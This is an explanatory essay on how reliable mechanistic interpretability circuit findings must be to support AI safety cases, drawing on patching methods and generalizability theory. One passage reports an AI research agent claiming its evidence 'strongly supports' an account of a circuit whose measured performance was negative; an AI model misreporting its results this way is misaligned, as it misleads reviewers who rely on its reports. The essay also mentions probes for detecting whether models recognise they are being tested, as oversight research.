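# How reliable must interpretability findings be before they can support safety claims?

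## Circuits, safety cases and why repeatability matters

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that produce its behavior. Developers don't design these parts. They choose a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and they end up with a working system whose internals nobody can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes the field's task as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, hypothesize what each part does, and then test those hypotheses.

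Interpretability researchers hope to catch signs of dangerous reasoning inside a model and to predict how it will act in situations nobody has tested. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, so a correct account of the model's mechanism would help anyone who has to decide whether the model is safe. Developers have begun to cite interpretability findings for that purpose. Whether the findings can support safety claims depends partly on their reliability, the degree to which a finding stays the same when conditions that should not matter change (a fresh sample of prompts, say, or a different analyst). A finding that changes whenever someone repeats the work is weak support for any claim about the model. But a reliable finding can still be wrong, since two teams can make the same mistake, so researchers must argue separately for validity, the degree to which the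 evidence supports what they say the finding shows.

### One sentence in one small model

The field's standard example is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader of English would complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, does the same. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and generated similar sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

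They also needed a measure finer than right or wrong. Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word. The logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to giving the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The task suits interpretability work because it can be solved by finding the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Researchers can then look for something like that procedure inside the model.

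To look, they need a map of the model's components and the connections between them, called its computational graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. In a survey titled *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this design is easier to analyse because every component adds its output to a shared running total, which later components read. The input to any component is therefore a sum, with a separate term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge, a connection through which one component passes information to another. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

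A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers report as producing a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task has 26 attention heads, and its main groups of heads follow the recipe fairly closely. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and those later heads copy the remaining name to the output. Most later work reports circuits as sets of edges. Barez and colleagues also describe newer research that traces the model's decision on a single prompt, often through learned features instead of whole components. The name task belongs to the older line of research, which looks for one circuit that serves a whole class of prompts.

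### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether an edge matters by interfering with it and watching the output. The usual method uses two prompts. The clean prompt is the original sentence, and the corrupted prompt is nearly identical but lacks the information the task depends on. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but neither Mary nor John is repeated, and the model assigns the two names about equal probability.

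In activation patching, researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activity on every edge. Then they run the clean prompt again, overwriting one edge with its value from the corrupted run. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the edge was carrying something the model used. The edge probably wasn't if the lead stays the same, although another route to the same answer may have compensated for the loss.

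Patching is one kind of ablation, in which researchers replace a component's activity with another value to see what changes. The replacement can also be zero, or the component's average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant, and they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred values from a different prompt, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach on its own. Yet on two toy models with a known algorithm built in, their automated method did poorly with values from a different prompt and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

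### From prompts to a circuit in four steps

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time. Conmy and colleagues automated much of that search. In most methods since then, researchers score each edge on each prompt pair, average the scores over prompts, select edges, and test the faithfulness of the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) frames this procedure as a problem in statistics.

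The score for an edge on one pair of prompts is the change that patching it causes:

score = (logit difference with the edge patched) − (logit difference on the clean run)

A score of −0.5 would mean that corrupting this one edge cuts Mary's lead by half a logit. The score depends on the prompt pair as well as the edge, so different names or a different corrupted sentence will generally give a different score for the same edge.

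Researchers want to know the edge's expected score over every sentence of the relevant type. They cannot run every sentence, so, like pollsters, they estimate it by averaging over a sample (Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 sentences). Another 1,000 sentences would give a somewhat different estimate.

Selection turns the averages into a circuit. The simplest rule keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so edges that work against the right answer count too. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph, deleting every edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search because it gave better circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. Each of these rules either keeps an edge or drops it. If a rule keeps 400 edges, the 401st is left out even when its score almost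 equals the 400th's, and a slightly different sample of sentences could swap the two. Méloux and colleagues say this step can turn small fluctuations in the scores into large differences between circuits.

The last step checks faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the model runs on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. They put the result on a common scale:

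faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's logit difference on clean prompts, b′ is its logit difference on corrupted prompts, and m is the circuit's logit difference. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges (about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads by a slightly different method and found a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

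More than one circuit can be highly faithful to the same behaviour. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, copied the name instead. They also found that a smaller, "naive" circuit without the backups was about as faithful as the full one. If a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough, a circuit containing just one of them can pass the faithfulness test, whichever one it is.

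Researchers also disagree on what the test should reward. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that faithfulness is often defined ad hoc and splits it into two measures, one for how well the circuit performs the task and one for how closely it matches the full model. A circuit that leaves out the edges working against "Mary" could outperform the full model, which would improve its result on the first measure and worsen it on the second. A more basic worry is that ablating everything else changes the conditions in which the remaining parts operate. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) edited known circuits, including the one for the name task, and found that the standard test can score a circuit above another of equal size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

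### Why fast approximations replaced exact patching

Exact patching is slow. Méloux and colleagues estimate that it takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt pair, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small with 1,000 pairs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of swapping an edge's value without making the swap. EAP measures how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in that value, then multiplies this slope by the difference between the clean and corrupted values. It is faster because one backward pass, the same kind developers use in training, computes the slopes for all edges at once. Two forward runs and one backward run therefore score every edge on a prompt pair.

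EAP's approximation is like guessing the height of a distant point on a hill from the slope underfoot, and it fails when the ground curves. If the model's performance barely changes near an edge's clean value but drops sharply further along, EAP scores the edge near zero, although an actual swap would do a lot of damage. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the exact ones on a small model that completes Python documentation and found only a weak match (R² = 0.27, so EAP's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact ones). Even so, averaged over their tasks, EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did, which suggests that a rough score can be good enough to rank the important edges near the top.

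Hanna and colleagues' refinement, EAP-IG, uses a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the slope at several points between the corrupted input and the clean one, so a flat stretch at one end no longer hides the drop. Five points were enough in their tests, requiring roughly five times as much computation as EAP. The gain was large on some tasks. When the model had to choose between "is" and "are", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, a failure that EAP-IG avoided. EAP-IG helped much less on the name task, where circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8 in faithfulness, measured by logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

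So the faster, approximate scores add a source of error to the variation that exact scores already show from one prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues found that both are substantial, and that resampling the prompts alone can change the resulting circuit a good deal. Method designers have started to respond. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries in a competition on finding circuits did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable.

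### What a safety case and an audit ask for

This kind of variation matters to more than specialists because circuits are unlikely to stay in research papers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, packages the whole procedure for models with billions of parameters and lists among its intended users engineers who want a safety audit "grounded in a model's actual mechanism".

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before they were proposed for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch an example. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch, it is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a chain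 of claims leading to that objective, such as the claim that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such harm. The evidence supports the claims and includes test results, reports from outside experts and a record of how the developer obtained them. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and how much the model can improve before the developer needs a new case. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to accept it.

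In a safety case, a developer might cite a circuit as evidence, arguing that a certain harmful behaviour depends on that one circuit and that a safeguard disables it. If the circuit largely reflects the thousand prompts the developer happened to sample, rather than how the model works in general, the model may still produce the behaviour through another route.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It adds that, apart from techniques unique to one auditor, other auditors with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. It also lists agreement between auditors who have seen the same evidence as a measure of audit quality.

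Interpretability research does not reliably pass that kind of check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found both partly right and traced the conflict to differences in method. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), an automated system called MechEvalAgent repeated interpretability experiments done by an AI research agent and often found weak reproducibility. One reported correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 when the experiment was repeated. In another case, on the name task, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2%.

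Suppose a developer submits a safety case that cites a circuit of 400 edges with a faithfulness of 0.87. A second team studies the same behaviour in the same model, using the same four steps but its own sample of prompts. It also finds a circuit of 400 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.86, but only 250 of those edges are in the developer's circuit. The cause might be the choice of prompts, a cut-off that fell among edges with nearly equal scores, a model with two routes to the same output, or an error by one of the teams. A reviewer cannot tell which from the two faithfulness scores. Without the second team's work, the reviewer would have seen one circuit with a good score and no sign of a problem. With both reports, the reviewer, who may sit on a board or work for a regulator, must decide how much weight to give the first.

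## Reliability as a share of variance

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure things like ability and attitude, has long dealt with problems like the reviewer's. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 for an essay might have got 4 from another examiner or on another question. Nobody can measure the pupil's real writing ability directly, so psychometricians ask how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between pupils and how much comes from the test. They express the answer as a share of the variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean. The same calculation works for circuits, with edges in place of pupils.

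### One error term or several

In classical test theory, the older approach, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. "True" has a modest meaning here. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that it is the average score over repetitions of the measurement, and not some hidden fact about the pupil. Error is the gap between one observed score and that average. Reliability is the true scores' share of the variance:

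reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

In a hypothetical circuit study, a team scores every edge in a model on one sample of prompts with one metric. The metric is the measure of the model's output that the team watches while it patches an edge, such as the logit difference or the change in the model's whole set of next-word probabilities (we assume the two are on a common scale). The scores have a variance of 12 across edges. Lasting differences between edges account for 4 of this and error for the other 8, so the reliability is 4/12, or 0.33.

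The team could improve on this by scoring the edges on ten samples of prompts and averaging. Averaging ten independent errors divides their variance by ten, which would cut the error from 8 to 0.8 and raise the reliability to 4/4.8, or 0.83. This forecast uses the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics, which assumes that every new sample of prompts comes with entirely new error. If 3 of the 8 units of error instead come from the metric, because some edges look more important under the logit difference than under other metrics, all ten samples share that error and averaging can't remove it. The error would then fall only to 3.5, and the reliability would be 4/7.5, or 0.53.

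*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) shows the same mistake with real data from a Californian science assessment in which raters marked pupils on five practical tasks. With one rater, the reliability coefficient was 0.70. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.82 for two raters, but a calculation that separates the sources of error gives 0.72. Most of the error arose because pupils who did well on one task did badly on another, and having a second rater mark the same tasks doesn't reduce that error.

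Generalizability theory is a set of methods for separating those sources. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam developed it for measurements that can vary in two ways at once in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (1965). With Harinder Nanda, they then wrote the theory's defining book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory uses analysis of variance without the significance tests, to estimate the size of each variance component. A variance component is the part of the total variance due to one source or to an interaction between sources.

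### The universe behind a score

The 1972 book starts by observing that someone making a decision from a test score almost never cares about the particular questions, tester or day that produced it, since others would have served equally well. Ideally the decision would rest on the test-taker's average over all the acceptable observations, so the practical question is how well the observed score stands in for that average. Shavelson and Webb (1981) quote this remark at length in *Generalizability Theory*.

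In this theory, the objects of measurement are the things researchers want to tell apart, usually people. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the tester. The acceptable combinations of conditions make up a universe, and an object's average over that universe is its universe score, which replaces the true score. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues already distinguish instability due to redrawing the prompts from instability due to method choices, such as the kind of corrupted prompt. The prompt sample, the kind of corrupted prompt, the analyst and the training run could all be facets.

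The mathematics also applies to objects other than people. Shavelson and Webb describe a principle of symmetry, due to Jean Cardinet and colleagues, that lets researchers treat any facet as the object of measurement and count differences between people as error. The objects can therefore be whole models or the edges of one model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares five models' results on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (the software around a model that organises its work). Its facets are benchmarks and scaffolds, because the question was whether a model would keep its position if either changed.

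The investigator decides what belongs in the universe. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines one researcher who accepts as essay raters only college instructors with a doctorate in English, and another who cares about high-school teachers. Neither is wrong, but the first researcher's results may be of little use to the second. Lee and Harris likewise say that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. For the name task, one team might accept any sentence built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, and another might want any English sentence that repeats a name. A circuit that is stable across the templates may not be stable across the second, much larger universe.

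Researchers also have to decide how to combine the facets. They can apply every metric to every prompt sample, which is a crossed design, or give each metric its own prompt samples, which is a nested design. Nesting can be more practical, but if two metrics then disagree about an edge, researchers can't tell whether the metrics or the prompts caused the disagreement.

This is why Brennan favours a crossed design, with many conditions of each facet, for the generalizability study (G study), which estimates the variance components. A decision study (D study) then uses those components to predict how reliable another design would be. It can be done by calculation alone, and the planned design can have different numbers of conditions or nest facets that the G study crossed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the idea to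 language models that label or grade text. There, the budget for model calls is the only limit on the number of items, prompt wordings and repeat runs, so researchers can trade one off against another.

### Deriving Eρ² and Φ

Take a fully crossed design in which e stands for the edge, s for the prompt sample and m for the metric. The score of one edge on one sample with one metric is a sum of eight terms:

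X = μ + ν(e) + ν(s) + ν(m) + ν(es) + ν(em) + ν(sm) + ν(esm)

Here μ is the overall mean, and ν(e) is the edge's universe score minus that mean. The term ν(s) is the amount by which a sample of prompts shifts the scores of all edges alike, and ν(m) is the equivalent for a metric. The interaction ν(es) is positive when an edge scores higher on a sample than expected from the edge's average and the sample's average. The term ν(em) is the equivalent for edge and metric, and ν(sm) is a shift that all edges share for one pairing of sample and metric. The residual, ν(esm), combines the three-way interaction with unrecorded influences.

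These terms are uncorrelated, largely because of how the theory defines them, so their variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(e) + σ²(s) + σ²(m) + σ²(es) + σ²(em) + σ²(sm) + σ²(esm)

The team will use each edge's average score over n_s samples and n_m metrics. The variance of an average of n uncorrelated terms is the variance of one term divided by n. So averaging divides the sample components by n_s, the metric components by n_m, and the components that involve both by n_s × n_m. σ²(e) stays the same because every score in the average is for the same edge.

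Which components count as error depends on what the team does with the averages. Suppose it ranks the edges and keeps the top 400. A prompt sample that raises every edge's score equally has no effect on the ranking, so ν(s), ν(m) and ν(sm) drop out. What remains is the relative error, whose variance is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(es)/n_s + σ²(em)/n_m + σ²(esm)/(n_s × n_m)

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences in ranking:

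Eρ² = σ²(e) / (σ²(e) + σ²(δ))

Suppose instead that the team keeps every edge whose score exceeds a set threshold, as ACDC does in its own way. Now a sample that raises all the scores will push extra edges over the line. The absolute error includes these shared shifts as well:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(s)/n_s + σ²(m)/n_m + σ²(sm)/(n_s × n_m)

Putting σ²(Δ) in place of σ²(δ) gives the dependability coefficient:

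Φ = σ²(e) / (σ²(e) + σ²(Δ))

Φ cannot be higher than Eρ² because its error includes the same components plus three more. Both coefficients describe the edges' scores before a selection rule turns them into a list of kept and dropped edges. That list needs separate treatment.

### More prompts or more metrics

In the invented example, the variance components are 4 for edges, 2 for edge by prompt sample, 3 for edge by metric and 3 for the residual. The table shows the reliability that different designs would achieve.

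| Prompt samples | Metrics | Relative error variance | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 + 3 + 0.3 = 3.5 | 4/7.5 = 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 + 0.75 + 0.075 = 1.025 | 4/5.025 = 0.80 |

Going from one sample to ten raises the coefficient by 0.20. Further samples can add at most 0.04, because they don't reduce the 3 units of metric error. With ten samples and four metrics, the team has to score each edge 40 times. If it used those 40 scores on 40 samples with one metric, the coefficient would be only 0.56.

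Brennan's science data follow the same pattern. Ten tasks marked by one rater give a Φ of 0.80, while five tasks marked by three raters give 0.70, even though the second design collects 15 marks instead of ten. If the prompt samples in the invented example were nested, with a separate ten for each of the four metrics, the team would use 40 different samples instead of ten, and Eρ² would rise from 0.80 to 0.82.

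Φ also depends on the other three components. Suppose, again with invented values, that these are 1 for prompt sample, 2 for metric and 1 for their interaction. With ten samples and one metric, Φ is 4/9.7, or 0.41, while Eρ² is 0.53. The scores are therefore better evidence about which edges matter most than about which edges pass a threshold.

Brennan notes that Eρ² is approximately the correlation to expect between two repetitions of the whole procedure, each with newly drawn conditions. With a coefficient of 0.53, if a second team scored the same edges using its own ten samples and metric, the two teams' scores would correlate at about 0.53. Reviewers can use this estimate, which a faithfulness score doesn't provide.

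In practice, variance components have to be estimated, and Shavelson and Webb call these estimates the theory's Achilles heel. They report simulations by Philip Smith in which the variance between objects was poorly estimated unless the study had at least 800 observations, and estimating the facets' own variances required at least eight conditions of each facet. A study of edges has many objects, but few circuit studies use eight metrics. Studies that compare models also have too few objects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated a coefficient of 0.251 for its five models, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. It projected a coefficient of 0.51 for a larger design with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but that projection depends on the same uncertain components.

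### The same data, 0.53 or 0.93

So far the metric has been a random facet, because the team used one metric but wanted its result to hold for others. If the team instead decides that it cares only about the logit difference, and that anyone repeating the work should use it too, the metric becomes a fixed facet.

Fixing a facet changes what counts as error. Suppose an edge scores unusually high under the logit difference. For a claim about metrics in general, that is a distortion. For a claim about the logit difference, it is part of the truth about the edge. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, give the same explanation for essays marked on a fixed set of rating scales, where a pupil's particular strengths on those scales become part of the universe score. In the invented example, the 3 units for edge by metric therefore move from the error to the signal:

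Eρ² = (4 + 3) / (4 + 3 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 7/7.5 = 0.93

The total is still 7.5 because the data haven't changed. The team has only changed which variance it counts as signal and which as error. A second team using its own prompts and the same metric would get scores that correlate with the original ones at about 0.93. The correlation would be about 0.53 if it also chose its own metric.

Both figures are correct, but they apply to different claims. The reliability of 0.93 applies to the claim that these edges matter most to the logit difference on this task. The claim that they matter most to the model's behaviour on this task has a reliability of 0.53, unless "behaviour" just means the logit difference. A developer who cites 0.93 for the claim about behaviour overstates the evidence.

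*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an even larger gap in real measurements. It examines probes meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers use the probes' scores to compare models. Published descriptions of the method leave open details such as which layers to include and whether to shorten long prompts, so Noël tried 12 implementations that all fitted the descriptions. For a comparison of four models, the coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation fixed and 0.041 when the claim had to hold across implementations. Two teams could therefore follow the same published method and rank the models quite differently.

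Researchers can also fix a facet without meaning to. Lee and Harris describe an investigator who wants to know whether candidates for a degree course would keep their rank order on different questions at a different time, but who reports coefficient alpha, a common reliability statistic, from a single sitting. Alpha does not account for the change of occasion, so it will probably overstate the reliability the investigator wanted to measure. Similarly, a circuit research team that redraws its prompts many times but never changes the metric, the ablation or the analyst has fixed those three facets, and its coefficient measures reliability only across prompts.

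A team cannot improve its result by fixing every facet, because at least one has to be random for the coefficient to mean anything. If all of them are fixed, each repetition uses the same conditions, so the error variances are zero by definition and the coefficient is 1. Brennan calls this nonsensical, since no measurement is that precise.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) shows how to state the choice openly. Song, Lee and Jiao compared human and AI raters on essays from a Chinese language exam. They treated the raters and the individual writing tasks as random because they wanted to generalise to other similar raters and tasks. They treated the two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, as fixed because every version of the exam would include both.

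### Nobody draws metrics at random

All of this treats the conditions in a study as a random sample from the universe, but interpretability researchers don't choose their metrics, ablations or analysts at random. They pick a metric because it is standard, or because it gave clean results on an earlier task. Jane Loevinger made this objection to psychometrics in 1965. As Shavelson and Webb report it, she argued that experts almost always choose the test items, and that the word "population" implies that someone could, in principle, list all the members. Her second point also applies to interpretability, since no one has a list of all possible metrics.

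The objection is weaker for prompts. A new set of sentences for the name task is a random draw, though only from the 15 templates, which people wrote by hand.

Brennan concedes that the assumption of random sampling is rarely if ever literally true, but defends it as a useful idealisation. It is at least weaker than the classical assumption it replaced, that alternative forms of a test have equal means and variances. For circuits, the classical assumption would be that every metric gives edges the same average score and the same spread.

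Shavelson and Webb, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, argue that whether the conditions are exchangeable matters more than how the researchers picked them. Conditions are exchangeable if those in the study could be swapped for others outside it without changing what anyone should expect. Recent studies of AI take a similar approach. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, treats 24 versions of an automated essay marker as examples of what a developer could defensibly have built. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompt as samples from a broader set of commonly used strategies.

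But exchangeability is also a claim, and it can be false for metrics. *MIB*'s two measures of a circuit can score an edge that works against the right answer differently, and averaging them could hide the difference. Shavelson and Webb discuss a similar study, which averaged observations of teachers across reading and mathematics lessons, although the teachers behaved quite differently in the two subjects. They suggest treating such a facet as fixed and reporting the results for each condition separately as well as together. For circuits, that would mean reporting one coefficient per metric and using each to support only claims about that metric.

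The coefficient also depends on which conditions the team chose. A team that compares three nearly identical metrics will find little edge-by-metric variance and report a high coefficient, while a team that seeks out unusual metrics will report a low one. Noël faced this objection because Noël had written the 36 combinations of prompt wording used in the study, and conceded that the size of the wording component depends on that design. Noël's defence was that two other groups had used their own wordings and published results within the range the 36 combinations produced. A team that makes a similar claim about metrics should list the ones it used, so that a reviewer can judge whether they resemble what other competent teams would choose.

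Someone who rejects the sampling assumption altogether still has to say what the finding applies to. Without an argument that other prompts, metrics or analysts would have given similar results, the finding applies only to those in the original study, but a safety case needs it to hold for inputs that nobody has tried.

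## When two circuits count as the same

A reliability coefficient compares numbers, and agreement between numbers is easy to check. Circuits are harder to compare because each is a list of edges with an explanation attached, and two teams can agree on one but not the other. In the reviewer's two reports, for example, each circuit has 400 edges, but only 250 are in both. Whether the second team has repeated the developer's finding depends on what the developer claimed.

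If the claim is that particular edges produce the behaviour, a second team should find the same edges. If the claim is that some edges matter more than others, the teams only need to rank them in a similar order. If a developer wants a small part of the model that can do the task by itself, the two circuits need to give the same outputs for the same inputs. A safety case may include only a one-sentence description, such as "the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one", in which case both teams' evidence has to support that description.

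These four standards don't form a scale from strict to loose, because two teams can find identical edges and infer different algorithms from them, or find few edges in common and still describe the same algorithm.

### Counting shared edges

For two circuits from the same graph, let a be the number of edges in both, b the number only in one circuit, c the number only in the other, and d the number in neither. Raw agreement is the share of edges that the circuits treat alike:

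raw agreement = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

The Jaccard index leaves out the edges that are in neither circuit:

Jaccard = a / (a + b + c)

Cohen's kappa, a standard way to compare two raters, corrects raw agreement for chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the average raw agreement between circuits of these sizes with randomly chosen edges. Kappa is 1 for identical circuits and averages 0 for random ones.

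Suppose a graph has 10,000 edges, and two circuits of 100 edges share 50. Then a, b and c are each 50, and d is 9,850. Raw agreement is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99, but two random circuits of this size would average 0.98. Nearly all the agreement comes from edges in neither circuit. The Jaccard index is 50/150, or 0.33. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0098/0.0198, or 0.49.

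Reading a Jaccard index as the percentage of edges shared understates how much two circuits overlap. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their edges, their Jaccard index is J = s/(2 − s), so s = 2J/(1 + J). An index of 0.8 therefore means that the circuits share 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of their edges. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable when researchers resample the prompts at least 100 times, but they stress that this figure is tentative.

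| Pair of circuits | Edges in graph | Raw agreement | Jaccard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges each, 50 shared | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 100 edges each, 1 shared (chance level) | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5,000 edges each, 2,500 shared (chance level) | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The reviewer's circuits: 400 edges each, 250 shared | 32,491 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The table shows that a Jaccard index of 0.33 is far above chance for two small circuits but no higher than chance for two circuits that each contain half the graph. Published circuits are rarely that large, but some contain nearly a third of the graph, and random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.2.

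Kappa handles only two circuits at a time. Statisticians have a similar problem in feature selection, where they pick the few useful variables from a large dataset and want to know whether a new sample would lead to the same picks. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) lists five properties that a stability measure should have. It should work for lists of different lengths, fall as the selection becomes more variable, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum if and only if all the lists are identical, and have a constant average for random lists. None of the 15 published measures the paper reviews has all five. Raw agreement and the Jaccard index lack only the last.

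Their own measure has all five. For M circuits, let f be the fraction of circuits that include a given edge, and q the average fraction of the graph that a circuit includes:

stability = 1 − [average over all edges of f(1 − f) × M/(M − 1)] / [q(1 − q)]

In the example with 50 shared edges, M is 2 and q is 0.01. The 100 edges found in only one circuit have f = 0.5 and contribute 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 each, while the other 9,900 contribute nothing. The average over all 10,000 edges is 0.005, so the stability is 1 − 0.005/0.0099, or 0.49, the same as kappa. Nogueira and colleagues prove that their measure always equals Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters.

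The formula also gives a share of variance, like the coefficients of generalizability theory. The denominator, q(1 − q), is the total variance of the keep-or-drop decisions. The numerator is the part due to edges that appear in one circuit but not another, and the rest reflects differences between edges that persist across circuits. Unlike Eρ² and Φ, this coefficient applies to the list of selected edges itself.

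Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from Fleiss and others on which kappa values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. For small circuits of equal size in a large graph, kappa is roughly the fraction of each circuit's edges that the other shares, so a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.6. Two circuits could therefore have "excellent" agreement by kappa and still fall well short of the 0.8 minimum for the Jaccard index. Nobody derived either threshold from the requirements of a safety case.

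All these measures also give every edge the same weight. Losing the most important edge lowers the score no more than losing the 400th, and swapping an edge for a near-duplicate counts as a full disagreement. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of near-duplicates for variables in a dataset.

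Comparing rankings helps with the edges near the cut-off, because an edge that slips from 400th to 401st has barely moved. The usual tool is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two teams put the edges in the same order. But most edges in a large graph have scores near zero, and their order is largely noise, so the correlation over the whole graph can be low even when the top few hundred edges match well. Rankings also can't show whether two edges are interchangeable, which requires testing what the model does without one of them.

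### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

When two teams find different edges, both could be correct if there is more than one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can happen, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then they ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that fitted the neurons' activity. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or some 45,500 explanations of the same network.

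They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. They tested each place by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful placements in total.

Most of these explanations are incompatible. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once lowered the count, but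 only up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

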